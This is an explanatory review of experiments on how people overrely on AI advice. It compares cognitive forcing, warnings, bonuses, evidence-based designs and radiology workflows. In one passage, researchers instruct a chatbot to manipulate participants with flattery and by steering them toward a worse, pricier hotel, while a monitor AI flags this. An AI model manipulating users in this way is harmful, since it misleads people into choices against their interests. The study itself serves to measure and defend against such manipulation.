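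People who decide first can still give up a correct answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The AI was wrong in 486 of the 2,160 cases. People's first answer, given alone, was correct in 203 of these, but in 94 of the 203 (46%) they gave it up in their second answer, after seeing the AI's. No group saw the AI's answer immediately, so the experiment can't show how many correct answers, if any, people kept because they decided first.

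### Questions about an AI's plan

Many AI tools now propose a plan before they carry out a longer task, which gives designers another chance to make people think. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with AI, such as analyzing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft, and most participants had to answer short questions about the plan before they could review the draft.

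Combining two cognitive forcing exercises seemed to be ineffective or even harmful in a study that compared four groups. One group looked for unstated assumptions in the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth went straight to the draft. Looking for assumptions alone reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental load.

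Finding an assumption in a plan may help because people can check it against the task. For example, if the plan assumes that every reviewer bought the product, a user can check whether the reviews support this. Imagining a different step also takes thought, but it may not reveal a problem with the existing plan.

Participants nevertheless found the "what if" questions more helpful. Users' impressions were a poor guide to what worked, as with the SLOW checklist.

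### Warnings in a long conversation

In a chat, a bad suggestion can appear among many good ones, and the user doesn't know when to be careful. In August 2026, Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether warnings help. Their 150 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then research a presentation about social media. At ten points, the researchers instructed the chatbot to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattering the user or describing one hotel much more warmly than another. Participants made a choice after each tactic, so the researchers could measure how often they went along with the chatbot.

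A separate AI monitored the conversation and appeared on screen as a cartoon dog. In two of the five groups, it barked and displayed a question about the chatbot's last message when it detected manipulation. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing. Two other groups instead received a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message.

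| Group (30 people each) | Went along with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a significant difference compared with no help. The researchers had expected the warning that required a written reply to work best, but it showed no clear benefit. Requiring a reply may not have done any harm either, since the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance (p = 0.19). People could also type anything they liked, so they could meet the requirement without thinking.

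Following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake, because a suggestion that comes after flattery can still be good. The hotel choice is a clearer test because the chatbot favored the hotel with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got a warning they could dismiss.

The warning apparently worked without making people better at noticing manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. If people don't notice manipulation themselves, making them write about it may add little.

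### Can the person find the error?

Forcing seems to work best on errors that people can find but usually miss. In the meal experiment, people could see the rice that the AI had overlooked. Users of the writing tool could compare an assumption with their instructions. But bias is very hard to see in a single risk rating, and most people couldn't solve the logic questions even when they tried. The employees who answered policy questions could look up the right answer, but they already rejected most of the invented text, so forcing could prevent few additional errors.

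In experiments for a thesis at LMU Munich, Zhang found that people are particularly prone to overreliance when a decision is hard. Designers would therefore most want to use forcing for hard decisions, but these are also the decisions where people are least able to correct the AI.

This explanation comes from comparing experiments that also differ in their participants, AI systems and forcing steps. Researchers could test it directly by using the same forcing step on errors that are easy, hard and impossible to check.

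### Repetition and alert fatigue

Zhang also found that people overrelied on an AI more after using it repeatedly. A forcing step that works on the first day may therefore have to overcome a stronger habit of relying on the AI a month later, when the step itself has also become routine. Chappidi and colleagues cite research suggesting that forcing can even worsen automation bias. They connect this with physicians' alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing too many, especially unfounded ones.

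The Claude Code testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, even though each request stopped the agent until they responded. Requiring a response therefore didn't guarantee that testers paid attention.

The cartoon dog could cause the same problem in longer use, because people who have to write a response to every false alarm may start typing anything that makes the box disappear. Judging by the detector's average error rates, people in the two groups that saw the dog's warnings received about 13 each over 28 chatbot replies. About four of these came after replies in which the researchers hadn't planned any manipulation.

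Research on computer security suggests some ways to slow this decline. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which people got used to repeated warnings more slowly when the warnings changed their appearance. In another, people ignored fewer warnings when these were timed so they didn't interrupt a task. Designs that temporarily blocked a risky action also made people two to three times more likely to make an informed decision.

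Most experiments on forcing are too short to show whether its effect lasts. Participants in the logic and jar experiment typically finished in under ten minutes, and the chatbot test took 30 to 40 minutes. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer, the most successful of their designs, might lose its effect if people saw it every day. They suggest showing it only when errors are particularly likely, or working it into the conversation in varying ways.

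### What does a successful interruption tell researchers?

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist who studies how people use data to make decisions, raised a different doubt in a 2022 blog post. She admitted being disappointed when a study finds that people decide better if something makes them stop and think. If a simple interruption is enough, people probably weren't thinking much before it, and researchers learn little from the finding about what to do next. She expects the harder problems to involve people who think carefully but start from a mistaken belief or intuition.

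The radiologists who counted evidence from one X-ray twice are an example, because a pause wouldn't have shown them the overlap.

Hullman accepted that stopping people might have a large effect compared with other remedies. She preferred researchers to say so openly instead of crediting a new explanation or chart that happened to interrupt people. A comment below the post, apparently also hers, proposes using forcing as a baseline. A simple interruption would show how much attention alone can achieve, and researchers could then measure how much a more specific design adds.

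By that standard, an experiment needs a group that pauses for the same length of time without any guidance. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment came close, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the wait's effect from those of the other forcing designs. The comparison of questions about an AI's plan provides some evidence that content matters, since both kinds of question interrupted people and one worked better. But without a group that only paused, it can't show how much of the benefit came from stopping.

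A better test would also need a realistic share of wrong advice. In the experiment with logic questions, implicit answers reduced the acceptance of wrong advice by 19 percentage points and seemed to increase the rejection of right advice by 8. This seems worthwhile when half of the advice is wrong. But if the AI were right in 90 of 100 disagreements and people reacted in the same way, they would reject about two more wrong answers and seven more right ones.

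People might react differently to an AI that is rarely wrong, because they have little reason to stay alert. To test this, researchers would have to follow people through weeks of ordinary work, plant occasional errors, and record what each person would have decided without the AI. They could then calculate the correction rate and the wrongful override rate separately, and see whether either changes as people get used to the forcing step.

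## What can be done instead of forcing?

Cognitive forcing is based on the idea that overreliance is a habit designers have to interrupt. A rival explanation is that people choose to accept an answer unchecked when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. If that is right, designers can make checking easier, give people more to gain from it, or change the kind of help the AI offers.

### When is checking worth the effort?

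In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that a person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the task alone. In their account, people weigh each option's drawbacks, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as money or a job well done. They often do this without noticing, and pick the option that seems most worthwhile.

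Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their model in words, but the veto formula can supply the arithmetic. Checking fixes a share (1 − *a*)*c* of the answers and spoils a share *aw*. If a right answer is worth *V* to the person, then:

expected gain from checking = *V* × [(1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*]

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a right answer earns 50 cents, and anyone who checks always finds the right answer. Checking then earns an average of 10 cents more per case than accepting the AI's answer. The table compares this gain with invented costs of effort, also in cents.

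| Task | Effort of checking without an explanation | Effort with an explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 2 | None, because the person checks anyway |
| Hard, clear explanation | 15 | 4 | The person starts checking |
| Hard, confusing explanation | 15 | 14 | None, because the person still accepts |

An explanation therefore reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI worth the effort when it wasn't before. The more accurate the AI is, the less a person gains by checking it. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, checking gains only 1 cent, and even the clear explanation is no longer worth reading.

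Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

- Highlighting the route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. It also seemed to make people more accurate there.
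- Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than a highlighted route, and they were no better than no explanation.
- When the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.
- Raising the bonus for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance in large mazes.
- People gave up more pay to see a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

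The bonus experiment is the best evidence that people choose how much to check, because only the pay changed. The results on difficulty are weaker evidence, because some people may have been unable to solve the large mazes without help.

The explanations were also unusually good, because a route through a maze proves whether the exit is right. A colored patch on an X-ray shows what influenced the program but not whether the patient is ill. This limitation may be why explanations made no significant difference on average in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed.

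Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by making it more costly to simply accept an answer, though this doesn't make checking any easier.

### Paying people for their own answers

In the formula, *V* is what a right answer is worth to the person who checks, which can be far less than it is worth to a patient or a loan applicant. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, examined whether better pay can close this gap. In their model, someone who knows how accurate both sides are will accept the AI's answer if:

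AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

If a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and solving the task takes effort worth 1 penny, solving it is worthwhile only for a person whose chance of being right is more than 1/6, or about 17 percentage points, higher than the AI's. A person who would be right 80% of the time therefore does best to accept an AI that is right only 65% of the time, even without any bias or misplaced trust. A bonus for people who solve the task themselves and get it right removes this incentive to accept a less accurate AI if the bonus equals the value of the effort divided by their chance of being right, which is 1.25 pence in this example.

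Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 blurry images into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Each of the three payment schemes had 60 participants and a maximum payout of £1.80.

| | Flat pay | Bonus on every image | Bonus on selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
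| Pay for a right answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly oneself | None | 3p | 6p, only if the AI's confidence was low |
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Right answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers where people usually beat the AI | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |

Both bonuses clearly reduced reliance, but the overall figures exaggerate the drop. With a bonus on every image, people accepted the AI's answer for 15% to 30% of images in each of the three types tested, so the overall figure of 13% can't be an ordinary average. The researchers gave more weight to participants whose behavior varied little, which would include those who almost never accepted an answer.

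The gain in accuracy is doubtful. Holstein and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but it is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is normally far too small an effect to detect with 60 people per group. The 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is more promising, but it is a quarter of a standard deviation and could also be due to chance.

Some participants also gamed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the answer the AI had just shown them. One admitted doing this even when the AI's recommendation was correct. Part of the apparent drop in reliance therefore came from people who still used the AI's answer but entered it themselves. Limiting the bonus to selected images reduced this, but it also increased mental load, and people completed fewer images.

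To pay such a bonus, an employer needs to learn later which answers were right and needs an AI whose stated confidence matches its accuracy. Holstein and colleagues consider medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation suitable because organizations there record individual decisions and often learn the outcomes. They expect it to be more difficult where staff earn a fixed salary or outcomes take years to appear.

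### Evidence without a recommendation

Designers can also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Most decision tools resemble Bluster. Miller calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI" and wants more tools to use it.

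Miller bases the idea on research showing that experts use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few likely options, then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation with an explanation instead makes a doctor work out why the program gave its diagnosis, when the real question is why the patient has these symptoms. Miller also cautions against designs that suppress intuition in favor of slow analysis, and cites a study in which intuition outperformed step-by-step reasoning in diagnosing digestive diseases.

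Evaluative AI gives the evidence for and against every option, whereas the implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested gave the argument for one answer and left people to infer that answer. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that takes a photograph of a skin lesion and lists the features that count for and against each possible diagnosis. The tool uses a measure called weight of evidence, which is based on how much more likely a feature is if the diagnosis is right than if it is wrong.

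*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared giving people evidence for and against each option with giving them a recommendation and an explanation. In two experiments, people given the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice, though underreliance rose slightly. They also paid more attention to the evidence and less to their own background knowledge, which could be a drawback if they have relevant information the AI lacks.

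In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), the approach tested took no more time than the alternatives. But the test had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the evidence helped people or the recommendations misled them.

Measuring only accuracy can also hide how a design affects people. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested five designs, including recommendations, evidence alone and no AI, on 290 people who judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported it. The study measured how well people could detect a theme separately from how readily they reported one. Two groups can be equally accurate even though one misses more themes and the other reports more that aren't there. In cancer screening, the first group would miss more tumors and the second would cause more needless biopsies.

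Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore. This excludes much routine work, such as a radiologist's daily list of scans. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But people who like the idea of Prudence may still want a quick answer at the end of a long shift.

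### Recommender, analyzer or devil's advocate?

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI. The 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They answered each item alone, then saw the AI's help and gave a final answer.

- The recommender gave its answer and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyzer highlighted the words for and against all three categories and marked the two most likely ones, without choosing between them.
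- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the person's first answer and suggested one alternative. It did this even when the AI agreed with the person.

People working alone were right about 80% of the time. Half of the conditions used an AI that was right 90% of the time, and the other half used one that was right 65% of the time. Participants knew which one they had. The weaker AI also produced weaker evidence, since the highlighted words came from the same model.

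With the stronger AI, people who saw a recommendation were significantly more accurate than those whose AI acted as analyzer or devil's advocate, mainly because they rejected fewer right answers. With the weaker AI, the analyzer group did best, but only its lead over the devil's advocate group was statistically significant. The analyzer did significantly reduce overreliance compared with the recommender. Ma and colleagues conclude that the best role depends on how accurate the AI is. The case for recommendations from a strong AI is fairly clear, but the analyzer's advantage over the recommender with a weak AI needs a larger test, because each condition had only slightly more than 20 people.

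A devil's advocate that always objects will mostly argue against right answers. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, the answers they agreed on would be right about 99% of the time with the stronger AI and about 94% of the time with the weaker one. Objecting to those answers would rarely correct a mistake and could talk people out of a right answer. A designer could limit the objections to cases where the AI's answer differs from the person's or the AI's confidence is low.

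People were also reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, whichever AI was behind it, and with the stronger AI they found it more complex and mentally demanding than the analyzer. Chiang and colleagues found similar resistance to an LLM devil's advocate that took part in group decisions. Such resistance could also discourage a human group member from raising the same objection.

### Improving the user's own plan

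An AI can respond to someone's thinking without attacking it. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) review their experiments on "process-oriented support", which helps people with the difficult parts of a task instead of solving it for them.

In one experiment, people chose investment funds to suit a given investor. A tool called RecommendAI suggested funds with short reasons. With another, ExtendAI, people first wrote down their own plan and reasons, and the tool then inserted comments about risks and factors they had overlooked. ExtendAI users had slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. They also seemed to feel more responsible for the result, whereas RecommendAI users tended to blame the AI when they were dissatisfied.

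ExtendAI includes a forcing step, since people have to write a plan before they get any help. Some participants said that writing the plan helped them think, but it also took effort. Preferences were evenly split between ExtendAI and RecommendAI. RecommendAI provided more new ideas because it didn't start from what people already had in mind. A tool that only comments on someone's plan may improve a mediocre plan without leading them to a better one.

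Airline pilots objected to recommendations for a more practical reason. They said they wouldn't trust an AI blindly, but also didn't want to review every suggestion during a busy flight. For decisions about diverting to another airport, Zhang and Reicherts describe a tool that gathered the relevant facts in one table and continuously marked possible problems at nearby airports. Pilots accepted it better than recommendations and relied less on wrong advice, while taking about as long to decide. They decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, probably because they already knew the facts they needed to check it. This fits the cost-benefit account, since the table left pilots with much less to check.

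### Choosing the help for each person and case

The best kind of help may differ from one case to the next, so *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to choose which kind to offer. In this method, a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. Participants decided which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, such as someone who had a bad back or wanted to become more flexible.

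The program could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, both together, or both on request. It chose according to five facts:

- whether the participant scored high or low on Need for Cognition
- what the question was about, such as safety or the person's goal
- whether the AI's answer was right
- how well the participant had done on similar questions
- how much the participant knew at the start

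The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of help and recorded the results. The program then learned from a reward that combined two aims:

reward = (1 − λ) × right answer now + λ × right answer later without help

λ is the weight on learning. When λ is 0, the program looks up which kind of help led to the most correct answers in each situation. There were 64 possible situations and four kinds of help, so the 142 people gave an average of only about 13 answers per combination.

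In two further experiments with 316 and 964 people, those who received help chosen for accuracy did significantly better than those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. Complementarity appeared in a different half of the participants each time. In the first experiment, participants with high Need for Cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. In the second, participants with low Need for Cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI.

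These results depend on information that no real system has. The program used the researchers' record of whether the AI was right, and mostly withheld help when the AI was wrong. Because there were only two options, a system with this information could always choose the right one without a person. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification is unrealistic. A real system would have to estimate its own accuracy, so it would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice.

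Help chosen to improve learning was less successful. In the first experiment, low scorers learned more from it than from help chosen to improve accuracy, but the second experiment didn't confirm this. High scorers learned about the same amount with every kind of help.

The experiments also cast doubt on the theory behind forcing. In the second one, low scorers who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, so they had presumably thought about what they read. But they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. Even people who think carefully can be misled by explanations like those given for the wrong answers, which were true but irrelevant. For example, one explanation was that running is intense, when the person wanted to become flexible.

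When people had to click to see the AI's suggestion, a design the meal experiment had treated as cognitive forcing, high scorers clicked 52% of the time and low scorers only 21%. For many low scorers, offering help on request was almost the same as offering none. Seeing fewer suggestions would reduce their overreliance but also deprive them of good advice.

A workplace version would need to track what each employee knows and how much they enjoy thinking. Employers could use these records to judge or discriminate against staff, so Buçinca and colleagues want workers to decide what the system tracks and what its goals are.

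### Explaining the mistake a person is likely to make

Long-term use of AI can erode people's skills, and therefore their ability to catch its errors. Bucinca (2025), in *Worker-Centric AI for Decision Support*, argues that designers should aim to build people's skills as well as improve their decisions. One way is to write explanations that address what people are likely to get wrong.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that someone who asks "why this?" usually means "why this instead of what I expected?". In one example, an AI recommends Pilates to Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favor of Pilates, including that it is gentle, takes place indoors and suits groups.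 A contrastive explanation mentions that many people would choose resistance training, then concentrates on the difference that matters, flexibility.

The system produces such an explanation in four steps:

1. One model picks the best exercise.
2. A second model, trained on the answers of people without AI, predicts what a person would probably choose instead.
3. The system compares the two options on intensity, goals and preferences, and keeps only the points on which they differ.
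4. A language model, GPT-4 in this case, turns those points into a short text.

The researchers tested this with 628 people, who chose among seven exercises. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with one kind of help or none, and then another five alone. The simulated AI was right 71% of the time. The table shows people's scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five.

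| Help on the 14 middle questions | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 47% |

People who saw comparisons with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions during the exercise were about as accurate. The gain was 8 points, less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted. The advantage over comparisons with a random alternative was only marginally significant, so part of the benefit may come from comparing any two options.

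The comparison with the person's own answer included a forcing step, because people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These participants didn't learn significantly more than people with ordinary explanations, although in theory this comparison should have worked best because the system had their actual answer and didn't have to predict it. They also felt less competent and less free than people who saw the predicted answer. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, because an AI that criticizes every decision after the fact can seem like a micromanager.

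To predict a person's answer, the system needs records of how similar people decide without AI, and these may become scarce once everyone uses AI. The prediction also describes an average person, so an expert who had a different alternative in mind would get a comparison that doesn't address it. When the AI was wrong in this experiment, it recommended the most common human mistake and compared it with the second most common one. Neither option was right, so a well-written comparison could reinforce the misconception it should correct.

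### How the alternatives compare with forcing

The experiments used different tasks, people and AI systems, so the table can only give a rough comparison.

| Approach | Accuracy | Effort | Learning | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing (meal experiment) | Better when the AI was wrong, no gain overall | An extra step or wait | No data | People found it more complex |
| Explanation that is easy to check | Higher in large mazes | Less work to check | No data | People gave up pay to have it |
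| Bonus on selected images | Slightly higher, perhaps by chance | Higher mental load | No data | No data |
| Analyzer | Worse than a recommendation from a strong AI, perhaps better from a weak one | More to read than a recommendation | No data | Good with a weak AI |
| Devil's advocate | Worse than a recommendation from a strong AI | High with a strong AI | No data | Poor |
| Adaptive help | Higher, if the system knows when the AI is wrong | Depends on the case | Inconsistent | No clear change in enjoyment |
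| Comparison with a predicted answer | About the same as with an ordinary explanation | Less to read than an ordinary explanation | Higher | Better than answering first |

Explanations that are easy to check have the fewest drawbacks, but they exist only for some tasks. A program can highlight the clause in a contract that supports its answer, or the line of code that causes an error. It can't point to similar proof that a borrower will default in three years. For such predictions, designers can use an analyzer or adaptive help, but both depend on knowing how reliable the AI is.

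Bonuses can motivate people who could find the AI's error but don't bother to look, as in the large mazes, but people who lack the knowledge to find it would gain more from a contrastive explanation. Contrastive explanations are also the only approach here that might make people better at catching the AI's errors later, when the help is gone or wrong.

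## What changes when the person or the AI goes first?

Making radiologists record a rating before they see the AI's answer is usually described as cognitive forcing, but it also makes the AI a check on the radiologist's work and affects whose judgment shapes the final answer. Changing the order of work therefore changes decision control, social position and cognitive forcing together, even if the designer meant to change only one.

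### One mammogram in four workflows

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) shows a mammogram with a mass that turned out to be a 5-millimeter cancer. Suppose a radiologist reading alone misses it, but an AI marks it. The table shows what would happen to this scan in four workflows.

| Workflow | What happens to the scan | Real authority | Apparent checker | Thinking required |
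|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, then AI | The radiologist clears it, then sees the mark | Mostly the radiologist | The AI | A full search, then a second look at a finished reading |
| AI, then person | The radiologist sees the mark on opening the scan | Shared, because the mark guides the search | The radiologist | Judging the mark and still searching the rest |
| AI sorts the scans | A high score sends it to two radiologists | The AI over how many people look, the radiologists over what they conclude | The radiologists | A full search by each reader, who may already know the score |
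| Both separately | The radiologist clears it, the AI flags it, and a third reader decides | The third reader, if the two disagree | The third reader | A full search, and another one for disputed scans |

A person formally makes the decision in all four workflows, but each has a different weak point. If the AI goes first, the radiologist may stop searching where it has marked nothing. In a study described by Diagnostic Imaging in July 2026, radiologists handled false alarms well, but their search could weaken when the AI marked nothing. If the AI sorts the scans, a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, and the low score leads that reader to expect nothing. If the radiologist and the AI work separately, nobody reviews a cancer that both have missed.

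An AI can also go first without giving an answer. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposed workflow in which AI gathers relevant background from a patient's records before the radiologist takes over.

### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the two simplest orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight gave their own answers first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. The AI combined eight neural networks and flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. The correct answers came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other readings, and when selecting X-rays, the researchers favored those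 on which these readers had disagreed.

| | AI alone | AI shown first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Missed findings that were present | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Reported findings that were absent | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | – | 71% | 65% |
| Found the AI useful (share of images) | – | 36% | 17% |

Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the possible findings were present. Someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%, more than either group of radiologists.

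The AI's flags had more influence on radiologists who saw them before answering. These radiologists reported the finding 20% of the time when the AI's confidence was just below 60%, so that no flag appeared, and 48% of the time when it was just above. Among those who answered before seeing the flags, the figures were 25% and 40%.

The radiologists who answered first made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that the AI contradicted, so their results are close to what they would have achieved without it. Answering first took about the same time overall, averaging 191 seconds per image compared with 189.

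In the same study, answering first raised the correction rate *c* from 62% to 66% and the wrongful override rate *w* from 4% to 6% for findings on which radiologists usually agree. According to the veto formula, this would improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they follow the same pattern as in the meal experiment.

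The order also affected how radiologists dealt with disagreement with the AI. When they reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who had seen the AI's answers first wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had answered first. These averages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a colleague's opinion. The radiologists also had no patient histories and knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers.

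People don't always stick to their first answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed 36% of these wrong ratings when they saw them before giving their own, and changed their own rating to match in 34% of cases when they saw them afterwards. They may have followed the AI more often than the veterinary radiologists did because moving a rating by one category is a smaller change than reversing a yes-or-no diagnosis.

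Heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates. But the radiologists always used the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may have contributed.

People can also revise an answer for good or bad reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a rating because the AI pointed to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

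### Keeping the AI's answer out of sight

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several workflows using data from four medical studies. In one, called displacement, a doctor answers without seeing the AI's answer. If the doctor and the AI agree, their answer is final. Otherwise, a second doctor's answer settles the case.

| | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
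|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | Up to 90 |
| Doctors alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Doctor, then AI | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| AI, then doctor | 84% | **82%** | – | – |
| Separate answers, second doctor settles | **87%** | 63% | **89%** | **85%** |

Only the MRI and ECG studies tested both orders, and showing the AI's answer first worked better in both. In the MRI study, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer ended up only one point above doctors who worked without the AI. Like the veterinary radiologists, they probably made little use of it.

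The AI-first group's accuracy on ECGs is surprisingly high. The AI was right 70% of the time, so to reach 82%, participants must have corrected at least 40% of its errors. Yet people in the other group were right only 54% of the time without the AI. The AI-first group may have been more skilled, but the researchers didn't measure its unaided accuracy.

Keeping the answers separate was the most accurate workflow in three of the four studies, although its lead on the spine X-rays was only one point. A formula explains why it did poorly on the ECGs. If doctors are right with probability *H*, the AI is right with probability *A*, and their errors are independent:

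accuracy = *HA* + (1 − *H*)*AH* + *H*(1 − *A*)*H*

The formula's first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where only the AI is right and the second doctor agrees with it. The third covers cases where only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees with the first. The formula gives 87% for the MRI study and 64% for the ECG study, close to the reported results.

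It also implies that this workflow beats the AI alone only if *A* is below *H*² ÷ (*H*² + (1 − *H*)²). If doctors are right 76% of the time, as in the MRI study, the AI's accuracy must be below about 91%. If they are right 54% of the time, that limit falls to 58%, because the second doctor is barely better than chance.

Errors in real clinics are often not independent. For example, the AI and all the human readers may miss the same faint lesion. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, points out that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

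Cabitza and colleagues simulated the displacement workflow by combining answers that doctors had given separately. In practice, the second doctor would probably know that the case was disputed and might read it differently. The reported statistical significance is also doubtful, because the margin of error for this workflow depended on how many times the researchers ran the simulation, not on how many doctors took part.

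We can't attribute the advantage solely to less contact with the AI, because the workflow also adds a second doctor when the first disagrees with the AI. On the MRI scans, they disagreed in 32% of cases. A fair comparison would give the AI-first workflow the same additional help.

### A score that decides how many people look

The Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, called MASAI, tested a workflow in which the AI sorted the scans. It used Transpara, a commercial program, in 2021 and 2022:

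1. Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.
3. Radiologists could see the score before they started, but were told to turn on the AI's marks only at the end of their reading.
4. The researchers told them to recall women with the top 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

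Radiologists therefore saw the AI's score before their own reading and its marks after it. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence radiologists and called this a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should miss fewer cancers when they know that cancer is likely and raise fewer false alarms when they know that it is unlikely.

Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without, in groups of almost equal size. False alarms hardly differed, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. The number of readings was 61,248 with AI and 109,692 without. Despite the instruction, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women with the highest scores, so they kept authority over recalls. But about 92% of the scans had no second reader because of their score.

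The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but doesn't establish a decrease. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the trial wasn't large enough to show one.

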